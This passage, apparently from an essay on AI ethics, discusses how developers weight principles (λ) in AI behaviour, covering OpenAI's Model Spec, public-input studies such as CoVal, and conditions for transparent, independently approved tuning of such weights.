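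Developers can also write principles without numbers. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the guidance into hard rules, which no user or developer can override, and defaults, which they can. A hard rule works like an infinite λ. No λ describes a default, because someone with enough authority can override it regardless of how much good that would do. For difficult cases, the Spec lists considerations, such as avoiding irreversible actions and keeping side effects in proportion to the task, but gives no formula for combining them. OpenAI argues that greater intelligence would not remove the need for this guidance, since intelligence alone doesn't determine which ethical trade-offs to make.

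OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them, minimising harm, means both respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This resembles a blended objective in which some weights are infinite and the rest are unstated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show a model what to do in hard cases. Where that is true, training still produces a trade-off that nobody has chosen.

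The Chinese news report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026) explains that Anthropic guides its models with a written "constitution", which is also meant to make the values behind them more transparent.

Public answers have had a limited effect on OpenAI's Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible responses to sensitive requests. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. OpenAI says the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the Spec, which may explain part of this agreement. OpenAI adopted some of the changes suggested by the answers, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. Its staff made these decisions and did not check the final proposals with participants. The public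 had the least influence over the firmest rules, because OpenAI was less likely to change a rule the higher it stood in the Spec's hierarchy.

The participants had not weighed one principle against another, which makes their answers poor evidence for λ. They did, however, rate possible features of a response from −10 (avoid) to 10 (include). Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, turned these ratings into a score by adding up the features that a response contains:

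contribution of a feature = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The total is then divided by the highest score a response could reach. A feature that 16 people rate at −7 on average contributes −14, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. Two desirable features worth 7 each would cancel it out, so a statistic and a historical example could offset a sexist stereotype, although nobody asked participants whether they should. This is the closest OpenAI's published work comes to elicited weights for a chatbot. Hitzig and colleagues say there is no single correct way to combine such ratings and warn that using the score as a training target could amplify harmful preferences or reward superficial box-ticking. They recommend the score mainly for diagnosis and research.

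### Conditions for principled tuning

A developer who adjusts λ until the system does what the company already wanted is presenting a decision as a measurement. To avoid this, the developer should publish the questions, the respondents and the method of combining answers before seeing the results. In the earlier example, four methods turned the same answers into weights from 2 to 21.2, so someone who chooses the method after seeing the results can also choose the weight.

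An elicited weight should stay the same when the questions are reworded or asked again, because a number that changes with the questionnaire doesn't reflect a judgment about the rule. It also needs a reason that at least one serious moral theory recognises. Patients rely on their doctors for the truth, for example, which could justify a higher penalty for lying to a patient than for lying to a kidnapper. Without a reason, a designer can't tell a moral conviction from a popular prejudice, or decide what the weight should be in a case the survey left out.

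Some violations should be prohibited outright instead of given a weight. If the law forbids an act whatever its benefits, a company cannot use a survey to permit it. When many people say that no benefit would justify a violation, prohibiting it may also be fairer than giving it a high weight, because with a high weight the system would still commit the violation once enough people were at risk. The developer should be open about how many lives could be lost because of the prohibition.

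Before a developer deploys a system, the people who would bear the risk should see what the weight makes it do and be able to object. Cyclists may accept λ = 5 in the abstract and still have a fair complaint if they are nearly always the ones who die. An independent body should then approve the weight, because the developer has a stake in which weight is chosen. The German commission similarly called for public guidance on programming, with review by a qualified independent body.

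Approval should cover the system's behaviour as well as the weight in its code. Savulescu and colleagues want the real decisions of driverless cars collected for ethical audit, because the computation behind them may be too complex for anyone to follow. If the audit shows that the system makes a different trade-off from the one the independent body accepted, the developer is running an unapproved policy.
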